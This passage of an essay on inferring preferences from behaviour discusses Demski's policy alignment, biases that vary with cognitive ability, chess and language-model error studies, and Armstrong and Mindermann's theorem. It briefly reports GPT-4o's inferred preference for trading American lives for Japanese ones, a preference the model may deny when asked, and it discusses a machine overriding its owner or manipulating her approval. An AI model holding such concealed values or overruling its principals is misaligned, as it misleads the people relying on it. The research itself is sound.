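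Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self can't reasonably want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, and that whether I could rationally come to want it depends on what the informed self could reliably tell me. The informed self could easily tell me that kulfi is ice cream, but a smarter agent might be unable to explain a plan that depends on a very long calculation in any form that a weaker agent could follow. In that case, what the smarter agent can reasonably recommend depends on the weaker agent's limits, which the idealisation was supposed to remove.

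These objections cast little doubt on the coupon case, because Mira has eaten ice cream before, has only one fact to learn, and would agree afterwards that she had been wrong. The objections matter more for major life choices, where people most want to know what they would prefer if they were wiser.

A more practical problem with this approach is that the observer has to see how the smarter agent behaves. He can't work out her policy from the weaker agent's policy without first separating that agent's errors from its preferences. And if the smarter agent still makes some systematic errors, then by the same argument the function inferred from her behaviour will be one on which an even smarter agent, who corrects those errors, does no better and usually worse. Observing a smarter agent removes only the errors that she no longer makes. Removing all of them would require observing an agent who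 makes no systematic errors, and no such agent is available.

### Keeping the policy and skipping the conversion

Demski, who defended utility functions as a compression of behaviour, has also proposed doing without them when a machine is supposed to help somebody. In *Policy Alignment*, he suggests that the machine should simply do what the person would prefer it to do, judged by her own probabilities and utilities together. If P_H and U_H are the person's probabilities and utilities, a machine that has received information e takes the action a with the highest value of

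Σ P_H(s | the machine does a when it has received e) × U_H(s), summed over all complete states of the world s.

The machine doesn't have to separate beliefs from preferences. Two people who make all the same choices will want the same things from it, even if their beliefs and preferences differ.

One worry is that the machine will also adopt the person's mistakes. If Mira believes that only 30% of her coupons work, she would rather have the cash, so a machine that has learned nothing about the coupons will bring her cash. Demski answers that such a machine can still act as if it had learned from evidence. Suppose it has a scanner that Mira trusts completely. Given her beliefs, the rule "bring the coupon if the scanner passes it, otherwise the cash" is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, so she prefers it to always getting cash, which is worth 0.6. The machine follows the rule, the scanner passes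 every coupon, and Mira gets her ice cream without the machine overruling her beliefs. The machine will still bring her the coupon if she trusts the scanner less, as long as she thinks it gives the right reading more than seven times in nine.

This partly solves the problem of false beliefs, but the machine needs to know more than her past choices. She would have made the same choices if she were certain that the coupons worked and cared little for ice cream, and she would then see no point in scanning anything. The machine has to find out how she feels about the scanner, perhaps by asking her. The scanner also doesn't help if she is certain that the coupons have expired, because she would then attribute any favourable reading to a fault.

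A commenter on *Policy Alignment* thought the proposal gave up too much, because an AI system that knows the winning lottery numbers and has no time to explain should buy the ticket even if its owner would disapprove. Demski replied that the answer depends on whether the owner regards the system as reliable about lottery numbers. If she does, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets when it knows the numbers. If she doesn't, he thinks it makes no sense for her to want it to act in ways she has good reason to consider unreliable. He applies the same reasoning to a plan that looks excellent to the machine and terrible to people, when there is no time to find out who is right. A machine that had learned their utility function and relied on its own beliefs would carry out the plan, whereas one that followed his proposal would not.

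The same commenter objected that a machine that copies a person's policy can't exceed her intelligence. But Demski's machine can also search through far more plans than she could, find those that are best by her own probabilities and utilities, and run any algorithm that she trusts more than herself. The commenter also raised the possibility that a machine could win her approval for a plan by explaining it, but worried that it would then be aiming at something it could manipulate.

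Demski concedes that people's probabilities are probably inconsistent, so the machine still has to work out which of their beliefs are irrational and which are real. An observer who infers utilities has the same problem with preferences. When asked whether the machine should take her to the parlour, for example, the short-sighted Mira looks one step ahead and says no. To bring her there, the machine would have to treat her short horizon as a mistake, and the evidence for that is no better than it was before. Demski says at the outset that he is ignoring irrationality and limited reasoning, which is reasonable for his purpose, but the conflict between inferred utilities and greater intelligence comes largely from errors of those kinds. His proposal also gives no measure for comparing agents of different intelligence, so it can't support a claim that one does better than another.

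### Do virtuous agents want to be smarter?

Manheim originally argued that because an agent has a utility function, it would do better on it by becoming more intelligent. This doesn't follow, because in the sense in which every agent has a utility function, the agent already does as well on it as it can. There is a better argument that many virtuous agents would still be interested in becoming smarter.

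An agent uses its own beliefs to decide whether to seek information, and it can do so without knowing which of them are false. Misinformed Mira thinks that a reliable check on her coupon would raise her expected utility from 0.6 to 0.72, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.12 for it. Although she is wrong about the coupons, she is right to want the check, which would actually gain her 0.4. She would see no value in checking if she were certain that the coupons had expired, but most agents are uncertain about many things, which gives them a reason to learn.

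The argument carries over to virtue if the agent cares how well its actions turn out. Suppose Jonas wants to be a good friend and isn't sure whether a colleague would enjoy a surprise party. Finding out will help him for the same reason the scanner helped. One participant reminded tailcalled that Aristotle counted practical wisdom among the virtues, and someone who never considers the effects of his actions isn't a very good friend. But this argument depends on a premise about what Jonas cares about, which Manheim had hoped to avoid.

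Some agents would not meet the premise. For tailcalled, a virtue is more like a procedure than a utility function. A procedure may involve predicting consequences at some point, as organising a party does, without requiring the agent to get better at predicting. Jonas, for example, may need some intelligence to follow his rule of copying the freezer's temperature into a log, but the rule gives him no reason to acquire more.

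The time and resources needed to become smarter also matter, because Blackwell's theorem applies only to information that requires neither. One participant imagined a superintelligent child who cares only about how much candy she eats in the next ten minutes. Improving herself would waste most of that time, even though it might bring her far more candy in the long run. A virtuous agent could similarly be content to act well today without working to increase its capacity to act well next year. The person who had asked the original question thought that virtuous agents that do and don't try to improve themselves were both conceivable, and that somebody would have to explain which kind developers are likely to build.

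Even an agent that pursues outcomes will not necessarily seek something just because it is useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) analyses the claim that such agents will seek power in a formal decision-theoretic framework. It finds at least some truth in the claim but concludes that it might have limited predictive value. Claims about which agents will seek intelligence likewise need support from premises about the agents' goals, their uncertainty and what they would have to give up to learn.

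## How errors differ with capability in people, chess players and language models

The argument about inferred utilities relies on two empirical premises, that the weaker agent makes systematic errors and that the more capable agent avoids at least some of them. If all errors were random, an observer with a good model of the noise could correct for them. If more capable people had exactly the same biases as everyone else, a utility function inferred from one group would be wrong, but it would fit the other group just as well.

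### Caution or carelessness?

Several economists have reported that people who do worse on intelligence tests are more averse to risk. They found this in a representative sample of Germans, among Chilean high-school graduates and among trainee truck drivers. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) argue in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* that the relation may be spurious, because the usual test of risk aversion can make careless people look cautious.

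The test is a price list in which each row offers a choice between a safe coin toss and a risky one. The safe toss stays the same, while the top prize of the risky one rises from row to row. A consistent person starts with the safe toss and switches once the risky prize is large enough, so the observer measures her risk aversion by counting her safe choices. Andersson and colleagues used two such lists, with prizes in Danish crowns. The safe toss pays 30 or 50 in the first list and 25 or 45 in the second. The risky toss pays either 5 or the top prize in every row of both lists.

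| Row | Top prize, first list | Top prize, second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 55 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 65 |
| 6 | 110 | 70 |
| 7 | 120 | 75 |
| 8 | 140 | 95 |
| 9 | 170 | 135 |
| 10 | 220 | 215 |

Someone who cares only about the average payment makes two safe choices in the first list, because the safe toss is worth 40 on average and the risky one is worth 32.5, 37.5 and 42.5 in the first three rows. A second person has the same attitude to risk, but on each row she loses concentration with probability e and picks at random. This lowers her average number of safe choices by e/2 on each of the first two rows and raises it by e/2 on each of the other eight, so she makes 2 + 3e safe choices on average, or 3.2 when e is 0.4. She looks more cautious than the first person, even though her random picks favour neither toss.

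Someone who would make S safe choices without errors makes S + (5 − S)e with them, so errors pull everyone towards the middle of the list. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the list. For example, without errors, a mildly risk-averse person whose utility for x crowns is x^0.75 makes three safe choices in the first list and six in the second. With e at 0.4, she makes 3.8 and 5.6, so she looks more risk-averse in the first list and less risk-averse in the second.

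If people with lower cognitive ability make more such errors, they should seem more cautious than others on the first list and bolder on the second. In a 2013 working paper, Andersson and colleagues tested this online with a random sample of Danish adults. They left out anyone who chose the same side on every row, and analysed 1,756 people for the first list and 1,142 for the second. They measured cognitive ability by how many of 20 visual puzzles each person solved in ten minutes. The correlation between ability and safe choices was −0.073 on the first list and +0.114 on the second. Among the 905 people who did both, it was −0.120 and +0.084. Higher ability can't make the same people both more and less averse to risk, so at least one of the correlations must come from the list.

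They then pooled the two lists and estimated risk aversion and noise together. In their model, a person takes the safe toss with probability

Φ(ΔEU / (τμ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ΔEU is the difference in expected utility between the safe toss and the risky one, μ is the range of utilities on that row, and τ measures how noisy the person is. When they assumed the same τ for everyone, people with higher ability appeared slightly less averse to risk. When they let τ vary with ability, the relation to risk aversion was no longer statistically significant, but the relation to noise was clear. Each extra puzzle solved went with a fall of 0.009 in τ, compared with a common value of 0.23 in the first model.

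So errors do change with capability here, but these errors are random, which supports the second premise and not the first. This also shows that an observer can go wrong even when the agent makes no systematic errors. If he treats the number of safe choices as a direct measure of taste, he will conclude that the careless person has a taste for safety, and more data will only confirm it. A careful person with the same preferences will then seem to want something different.

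A systematic error could also explain the reversal between lists, without random slips. Other researchers have suspected that people tend to switch near the middle of any list, and Andersson and colleagues grant that the earlier evidence fits this too. Someone with that habit would make the same mistake every time she saw the first list. Random slips would produce much the same reversal. The correlations are also small, and only about 11% of those invited completed the first experiment.

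Whether people avoid risk out of caution or by mistake matters for policy. People with low cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If this is because they dislike risk, there is little reason to persuade them to invest, but if it is a mistake, clearer financial products might make them better off. Andersson and colleagues found no support for the explanation based on preferences.

### Biases that clever people share

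Psychologists have documented many errors that go in a predictable direction. In the framing effect, for example, people judge an operation more favourably when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, observed in seven studies that many of these biases are uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These include the framing effect, anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), the sunk-cost effect (persisting with something because one has already paid for it) and certainty effects that violate the axioms of expected utility.

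Suppose Mira sits through dull films whenever she has paid for the ticket, even though she would rather go home. An observer who assumes that she makes no systematic errors will infer that she enjoys dull films she has paid for. If cleverer people stay in their seats just as often, the inferred utility function will predict their behaviour as well as hers. The observer will be wrong about all of them, and comparing people of different ability won't help him notice.

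Stanovich and West did find some biases that people with higher ability avoided better. One is denominator neglect, which can lead someone to draw from a bowl with 8 winning tickets in 100 instead of one with 1 in 10. Another is probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time and blue otherwise, someone who guesses red on 70% of the trials is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who always guesses red is right 70% of the time. Both premises hold for these biases. An observer who watched someone with denominator neglect might infer that the person likes large bowls, and a better reasoner who wanted just as much to win would then score worse on the inferred utility function.

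The result for the classic biases needs some qualification. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich's research group explains that many of these biases are quite independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, where each participant sees only one version of the problem. Somebody who hears only that 90% of patients survive has no second description to compare it with, so little alerts her to the error. The group also refers to university samples, which contain few people of low ability. This narrow range makes a correlation harder to find.

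An intelligence test also doesn't measure capability level, which depends on the person's own utility function. Someone with a higher score may waste as many evenings on dull films as someone with a lower one. tailcalled's example involves an agent that had stopped making a particular mistake, and these studies suggest we can't assume an agent has done so merely because it is cleverer in other ways.

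### Chess mistakes at different ratings

Chess makes it easier to tell a mistake from a preference because the observer knows that both players are trying to win and can use a strong chess program to check how much a move harmed a player's chances. Players may also have other aims, such as an exciting game, but one who loses a queen for nothing has probably made a mistake.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict human chess moves. Each network learned from Lichess games by players at a different level, from a rating of 1100 (fairly weak) to 1900 (strong amateurs). The networks correctly predicted about half of the moves, and each was most accurate for players rated near those it was trained on. Conventional chess programs were less accurate, even when the researchers weakened them by limiting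 their search, because a weakened program makes different mistakes from a weak human player.

A later version, Maia-2 (2024), replaces the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. This lets a researcher keep the position fixed and see how the predicted move changes as the rating rises.

Suppose a chess player can capture a pawn, but doing so will lose her queen three moves later. If 70% of players rated 1100 take the pawn and only 10% of those rated 1900 do, an observer who didn't know the aim of the game and assumed that players foresee the consequences would infer that the weaker players prefer losing the queen. Changing β in the Boltzmann model wouldn't correct this inference, because the model always gives the better move the higher probability.

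The best predictor depends on the players' rating, which is good evidence that their choices change with capability in regular ways. Overall accuracy is weaker evidence of systematic errors, since it includes many good moves that are easy to predict, such as recapturing a piece. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a network to predict when a player is about to make a serious mistake, which bears more directly on systematic errors. Even this shows only a pattern across many players and positions. One player may meet a given position only once, so whether she would repeat her mistake depends on which other positions count as the same.

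The Maia networks predict policies and don't infer what anyone wants. We can call a predicted move a mistake because the rules of chess determine who has won, but we have no equivalent check on what Mira should have for lunch.

### How language models fail when the goal is given

Researchers can also set a goal for a language model and run it on the same task many times, which they can't easily do with a person. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to measure how much of a model's error repeats from one attempt to the next. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question and split the average error into two parts:

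error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A share of 0 means the model always fails in the same way.

In their programming tasks, a model's code either passes a test (1) or fails it (0), and the target is 1. If a model passes on 30% of its attempts, its bias² is 0.7² = 0.49 and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so variance makes up 30% of the error. If a better model passes on 90% of its attempts, its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so variance makes up 90%. The better model is more "incoherent" because it fails rarely and unpredictably. But a model that always passes nine of ten tests and always fails the other has the same average error as the better model, and all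 of it is bias.

The target was whatever the researchers counted as correct. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), it was the right answer, and in programming it was code that passed every test. Open-ended questions about safety had no clear target, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied.

Bias in this sense differs slightly from systematic error. At the counter where Mira's coupons are all good, the target is to take the coupon. Misinformed Mira takes it 35% of the time, which gives a bias² of 0.42 and a variance of 0.23. Distracted Mira takes it 69% of the time, which gives about 0.10 and 0.21. Even random errors contribute some bias, because they all lead away from the best option. Hägele and colleagues also describe failures dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but misinformed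 Mira has the right objective and is wrong only about the coupons.

To study the effect of scale, they compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As the models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions.

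Hägele and colleagues also trained their own models on a small artificial task, finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface by copying the steps of a standard optimiser. As model size increased, the models came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

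Reasoning length had a more consistent effect than model size. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, variance made up more of the error on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up much more of the error in attempts with longer-than-median reasoning than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. Telling models to reason for longer usually reduced variance's share of the error slightly.

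Averaging several answers is the most direct way to separate errors that repeat from errors that don't. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias didn't change.

These results partly support both premises. Smaller models make errors that repeat, and larger models make fewer of them. But on hard questions, the remaining errors are increasingly random, and an observer can account for random errors by modelling the noise. A utility function would therefore be most misleading when the observer infers it from a weak model and applies it to a strong one.

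Hägele and colleagues go further and expect advanced AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited, because they believe none of their tasks had a badly specified objective. They accept that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors disappear. The models they tested also date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

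### Do language models have utility functions?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied to language models the conversion criticised in the argument. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring an answer of A or B. They asked each model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

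They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome is a random draw from a normal distribution. If outcome x has mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the probability that the language model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

When two outcomes' means are one unit apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 76% of the time. The means are the inferred utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested them by predicting the model's choices on pairs of outcomes they hadn't used for fitting.

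The fit improved with capability. Across models, the accuracy of these predictions correlated with MMLU score at 0.76. Accuracy was 92% for GPT-4o and about 50% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Larger models also gave lotteries values closer to the expected utility of their prizes, and more often chose the outcome with the highest inferred utility when answering open-ended questions.

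This finding and that of Hägele and colleagues can both be true, because the two papers measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other, with no correct answer to compare them with. Hägele and colleagues measured only how much of the total error was random. A model's preferences could become more consistent while its failures at long tasks become less predictable.

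The fitted model allows only for random errors. If a language model misjudges an outcome in the same direction every time, the fit includes the misjudgement in μ. Among their limitations, Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to the news that "cancer has been cured". It would be making Mira's kind of mistake, and its choices could still be consistent. Because models may start from different beliefs, their utilities aren't perfectly comparable, though Mazeika and colleagues report little distortion in practice.

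Mazeika and colleagues did correct for one regular error. When two outcomes were close in value, some models always answered "A", or always "B", whichever outcome it stood for. The researchers averaged the answers over both orders, which turns this habit into a 50–50 split that the fitted utility model treats as indifference. They argue that the habit is a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. GPT-4o, for instance, always chose "A" between $3,000 and a car, but had a stable preference when they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging also made the utilities fit better.

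The better fit doesn't establish their interpretation, because a slight bias towards "A" could also explain it. Such a bias would decide the model's choice whenever the two outcomes were nearly equal, and averaging over both orders would cancel it. Under either explanation, the correction works because the researchers knew that the order was irrelevant and could reverse it, much as Andersson and colleagues could combine two price lists with opposite biases. They couldn't do this for an error they hadn't thought of.

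Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions, reworded them or inserted them into long programming logs. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical of such tests. *Randomness, Not Representation*, their study of how researchers measure language models' cultural values, found that models' preferences were highly unstable across formats and that small changes in method could alter an evaluation's result.

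Some of the inferred utilities are disturbing. GPT-4o's imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly, but they regard its pattern of choices as evidence of its real values. The model may instead be making a systematic error by misreading the options, perhaps because it makes different assumptions about what would otherwise happen to the people in each country. A utility function could fit its choices well under either explanation.

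Mazeika and colleagues' results on delayed rewards suggest that greater consistency need not mean fewer errors. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, and found that more capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which people also tend to show. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If she chooses the $110 and can reconsider after 30 days, she will switch to the $100. Many economists would call this a mistake, but Mazeika and colleagues see hyperbolic discounting as a sign that the models care about the long term. If it is a mistake, the models made it more regularly as their capability rose.

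More capable models also agreed more with one another about which outcomes were better. We would expect this if the models had the same underlying preferences and the more capable ones made fewer errors. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping training data, which could give models the same errors as easily as the same values.

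## Telling one agent's mistakes from its preferences

In the examples so far, the observer chose a behavioural model before observing any behaviour. If he doesn't know which mistakes Mira makes, he could try to infer them along with her preferences. He would then look for a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the policy π he observes, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that he can't determine which pair is right from behaviour alone, even if he knows what she would do in every possible situation.

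### Any reward function fits any policy

The proof takes one step. For any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. The observer can therefore claim that Mira hates ice cream, or that she wants only to be cold, as long as he also supposes that she plans badly in a way that produces the behaviour he sees. The function built to fit a policy is obtained the other way round, by assuming a perfect planner and adjusting the reward function.

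Suppose misinformed Mira is never distracted, so she takes the cash every time. The table gives five explanations of this.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What a perfect planner would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Chooses well, but thinks that 30% of coupons work | Ice cream 1, cash 0.6 | Coupon |
| Indifferent | Takes the cash whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Either |
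| Greedy | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking the cash, 0 for the coupon | Cash |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking the cash, 0 for the coupon | Coupon |
| Reversed | Flips the sign of every reward, then chooses as the reasonable planner does | Ice cream −1, cash −0.6 | Cash |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. They can construct all three for any policy, and they can reverse any explanation by negating both the planner and the reward function. All five explanations fit everything Mira does, but they give different predictions of what she would do if she were smarter, which is what the observer wanted to know.

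A machine that acts for Mira could at least try to limit its regret, the gap between the best value it could have achieved for her and the value it did achieve. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the machine brings her the coupon with probability q and the cash otherwise. If the coupon is worth −1 to her and the cash 1, its average regret is 2q. If the values are the other way round, its average regret is 2(1 − q). One of these is always at least 1, half of the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues (2017) the general result that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. Judged by worst-case regret, a machine that tosses a coin does as well as one that has watched Mira for years. This standard is severe because it counts every reward function as possible, however odd.

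### Simple explanations

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. An observer might hope to exclude the odd explanations of Mira's behaviour in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann use the Kolmogorov complexity of a planner and reward function, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits Mira's policy takes a million bits to describe. Running its planner on its reward function produces her policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If those lines take at most 100 bits, every degenerate pair can be described in at most 1,000,100 bits, which is close to the minimum. Reversing a pair takes only two changes of sign, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's reward function from its opposite.

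Armstrong and Mindermann proved these two results for any programming language in which the extra steps are short. They need that condition because somebody could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable explanation. They explain in an appendix that counting running time as well as length doesn't help. The indifferent planner, for example, takes about as long to run as the policy. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the degenerate pairs but not a mixture that uses the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

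Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Part of their case is that describing human biases takes a lot of information. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of goods. They add that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour after thousands of years of trying.

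A lot depends on this conjecture, because showing that the degenerate pairs are within 100 bits of the simplest one doesn't show that the observer should believe them. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10^30. Suppose Mira's brain runs something like the reasonable planner on something like a stored reward function. The shortest description of her policy might then contain both, and a degenerate pair would be longer because it needs the extra lines as well. In that case, simplicity would favour the reasonable explanation.

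But Mira's brain may not store a reward function anywhere. The shortest description of her behaviour might then be about neurons and habits, and dividing it into preferences and mistakes would take extra information. Even if her brain does store a separate reward function, favouring simpler explanations barely helps rule out the reversed one. Its two minus signs may make it a few bits longer, but that difference depends on the notation, so the observer learns nothing about Mira from it.

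Knowing how an agent reaches a decision can help when her choices alone don't reveal her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls even though Bob is playing very confidently. She may want the money and think her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards alone and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants him to win. An observer can use this only if he knows what each step of her decision procedure means. In a real brain, he would have to know which pattern of activity represents Alice's chance of winning, and he can't assume that the pattern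 is labelled.

### A mistake or a different rule?

Philosophers had already met a similar problem in the study of meaning. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit our assumption that by "plus" she means addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant addition rather than quus.

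One view is that what a person means by "plus" depends on how she is disposed to answer. If she would say 125 when asked for 68 + 57, she means addition. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Jonas always forgets to carry, so he says that 27 + 15 is 32. He may be adding badly, or he may be correctly following a different rule that gives 32, and his dispositions are the same either way. We could say that he means the operation he would carry out if he made no mistakes, but to know which answers are mistakes, we would first have to know which operation he means.

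Jonas's forgotten carry raises the same problem as Mira's refused coupons. A complete list of dispositions is a policy, and the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also knows the whole policy. Kripke's conclusion goes further, because his sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule Jonas follows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that there is a true planner and a true reward function, and ask only whether an observer can find them.

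Several philosophers have held that we interpret people using a principle of charity. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to find a speaker's beliefs largely true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, because otherwise the interpreter has no reason to think the speaker means anything. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. Two of his principles are that the person's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, and that he should believe and want roughly what we would in his place.

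Charity easily rules out the strange explanations in the table, because the anti-greedy and reversed planners make Mira someone who reliably gets the opposite of what she wants, and the indifferent planner makes her wants irrelevant to what she does. The choice between the reasonable and greedy explanations depends on what the observer is charitable about. If he assumes that her beliefs are true, she knows that the coupons work and must prefer the cash, but if he assumes that she likes what most people like, she loves ice cream and must be wrong about the coupons. Lewis's version of charity can settle this if the observer knows her history, because anyone told by a colleague that the coupons had expired might well believe it.

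The same charity would mislead him about someone with unusual tastes. Suppose another colleague has heard the same rumour but dislikes ice cream. She takes the cash too, and an observer who assumes she shares our tastes will conclude that she avoids ice cream only because of the rumour.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also begins by treating an agent as rational and asking which beliefs it ought to have. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that Dennett does this to predict what the agent will do, while an observer who wants to help has to find out what it prefers. The difference matters because we can't use predictions to choose between explanations that all predict the same choices.

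Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people who agree about somebody's mistakes must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. These are called normative assumptions, because they concern which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The agreement is far from complete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who relies on charity therefore has to choose whose judgement to use.

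### Bets and attention

Some normative assumptions are much easier to accept than others. One is that people prefer more money to less, whichever way a coin lands. With this assumption, an observer can show that Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler, who had seen three heads in a row, held a false belief. She gave up $120 on heads and $90 on tails for $85 on heads and $120 on tails, which cost her $35 if the coin landed heads and gained her $30 if it landed tails. If p is her probability of heads and u her utility for money, the choice makes sense only if

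(1 − p) · [u(120) − u(90)] ≥ p · [u(120) − u(85)].

The bracket on the right is larger for any u that rises with money, so the observer can conclude that p is below 1/2 without knowing how cautious she is. If she cares only about the average payment, p is at most 30/65, or about 0.46. Since the coin is fair, her belief is false, and he can allow for it when he interprets her other bets.

The inference fails if she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, because a dollar won on tails is then worth more to her than a dollar won on heads. More bets on the same coin might not reveal this, for the same reason that no bet could reveal sunshine doubling Mira's enjoyment of everything. The observer also has to know the real probability. He knows it for a coin, but nobody knows it for many important choices, such as which career to take up.

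People also make poor choices because they haven't looked closely. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean (2015) assume that attention is costly and that people decide sensibly how much to pay. Their observer knows the true state whenever the agent chooses, and records how often the agent takes each option in each state. They prove that, for a given utility function, such a record fits their theory if and only if it meets two conditions.

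One condition, "no improving action switches", requires that the agent couldn't do better by replacing an option with another every time he takes it. For each option a that he takes and each alternative b,

Σ P(s) · P(a | s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0, summed over all states s.

At Jonas's branch, 30% of the coupons are good. Suppose their dates are now faint but legible, and he takes 80% of the good coupons and 10% of the bad ones. Then about 77% of the coupons he takes are good (0.24/0.31), compared with about 9% of those he leaves (0.06/0.69). If an ice cream is worth u to him and the cash 0.6, taking the coupons makes sense only if 0.77u is at least 0.6, and leaving the others makes sense only if 0.09u is at most 0.6. So u must be between about 0.78 and 6.9. Because the observer doesn't have to assume that Jonas reads every date, he can recognise a good coupon left on the counter as an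 oversight instead of treating it as evidence that Jonas dislikes ice cream.

The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares different decisions. Suppose an ice cream is worth 1 to Jonas and the canteen doubles both prizes on Fridays. On ordinary days he checks the dates as before and earns 0.24 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.6 = 0.654 on average. On Fridays he ignores them and takes the cash, earning 1.2. If he checked on Fridays instead, he would earn 2 × 0.654 + 0.6 = 1.908 over the two days, compared with 1.854 now, for the same effort. The effort of checking, however great, can't explain his habit, so he must be making some other kind of mistake or have different utilities.

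Caplin and Dean's theory assumes that an agent starts with the right probabilities and draws the right conclusions from what he notices. Misinformed Mira doesn't fit this assumption. Every coupon at her branch is good, and someone with the right probabilities would know this without looking at any. Under the theory, her taking the cash can therefore only mean that an ice cream is worth no more than 0.6 to her.

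### Temptation, false beliefs and noise

An observer doesn't have to assume that an agent's beliefs are correct if he lists the mistakes he considers possible and how likely each is. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this with false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random noise. The agent in the paper multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures how strongly it discounts the future, and then chooses as in the Boltzmann model.

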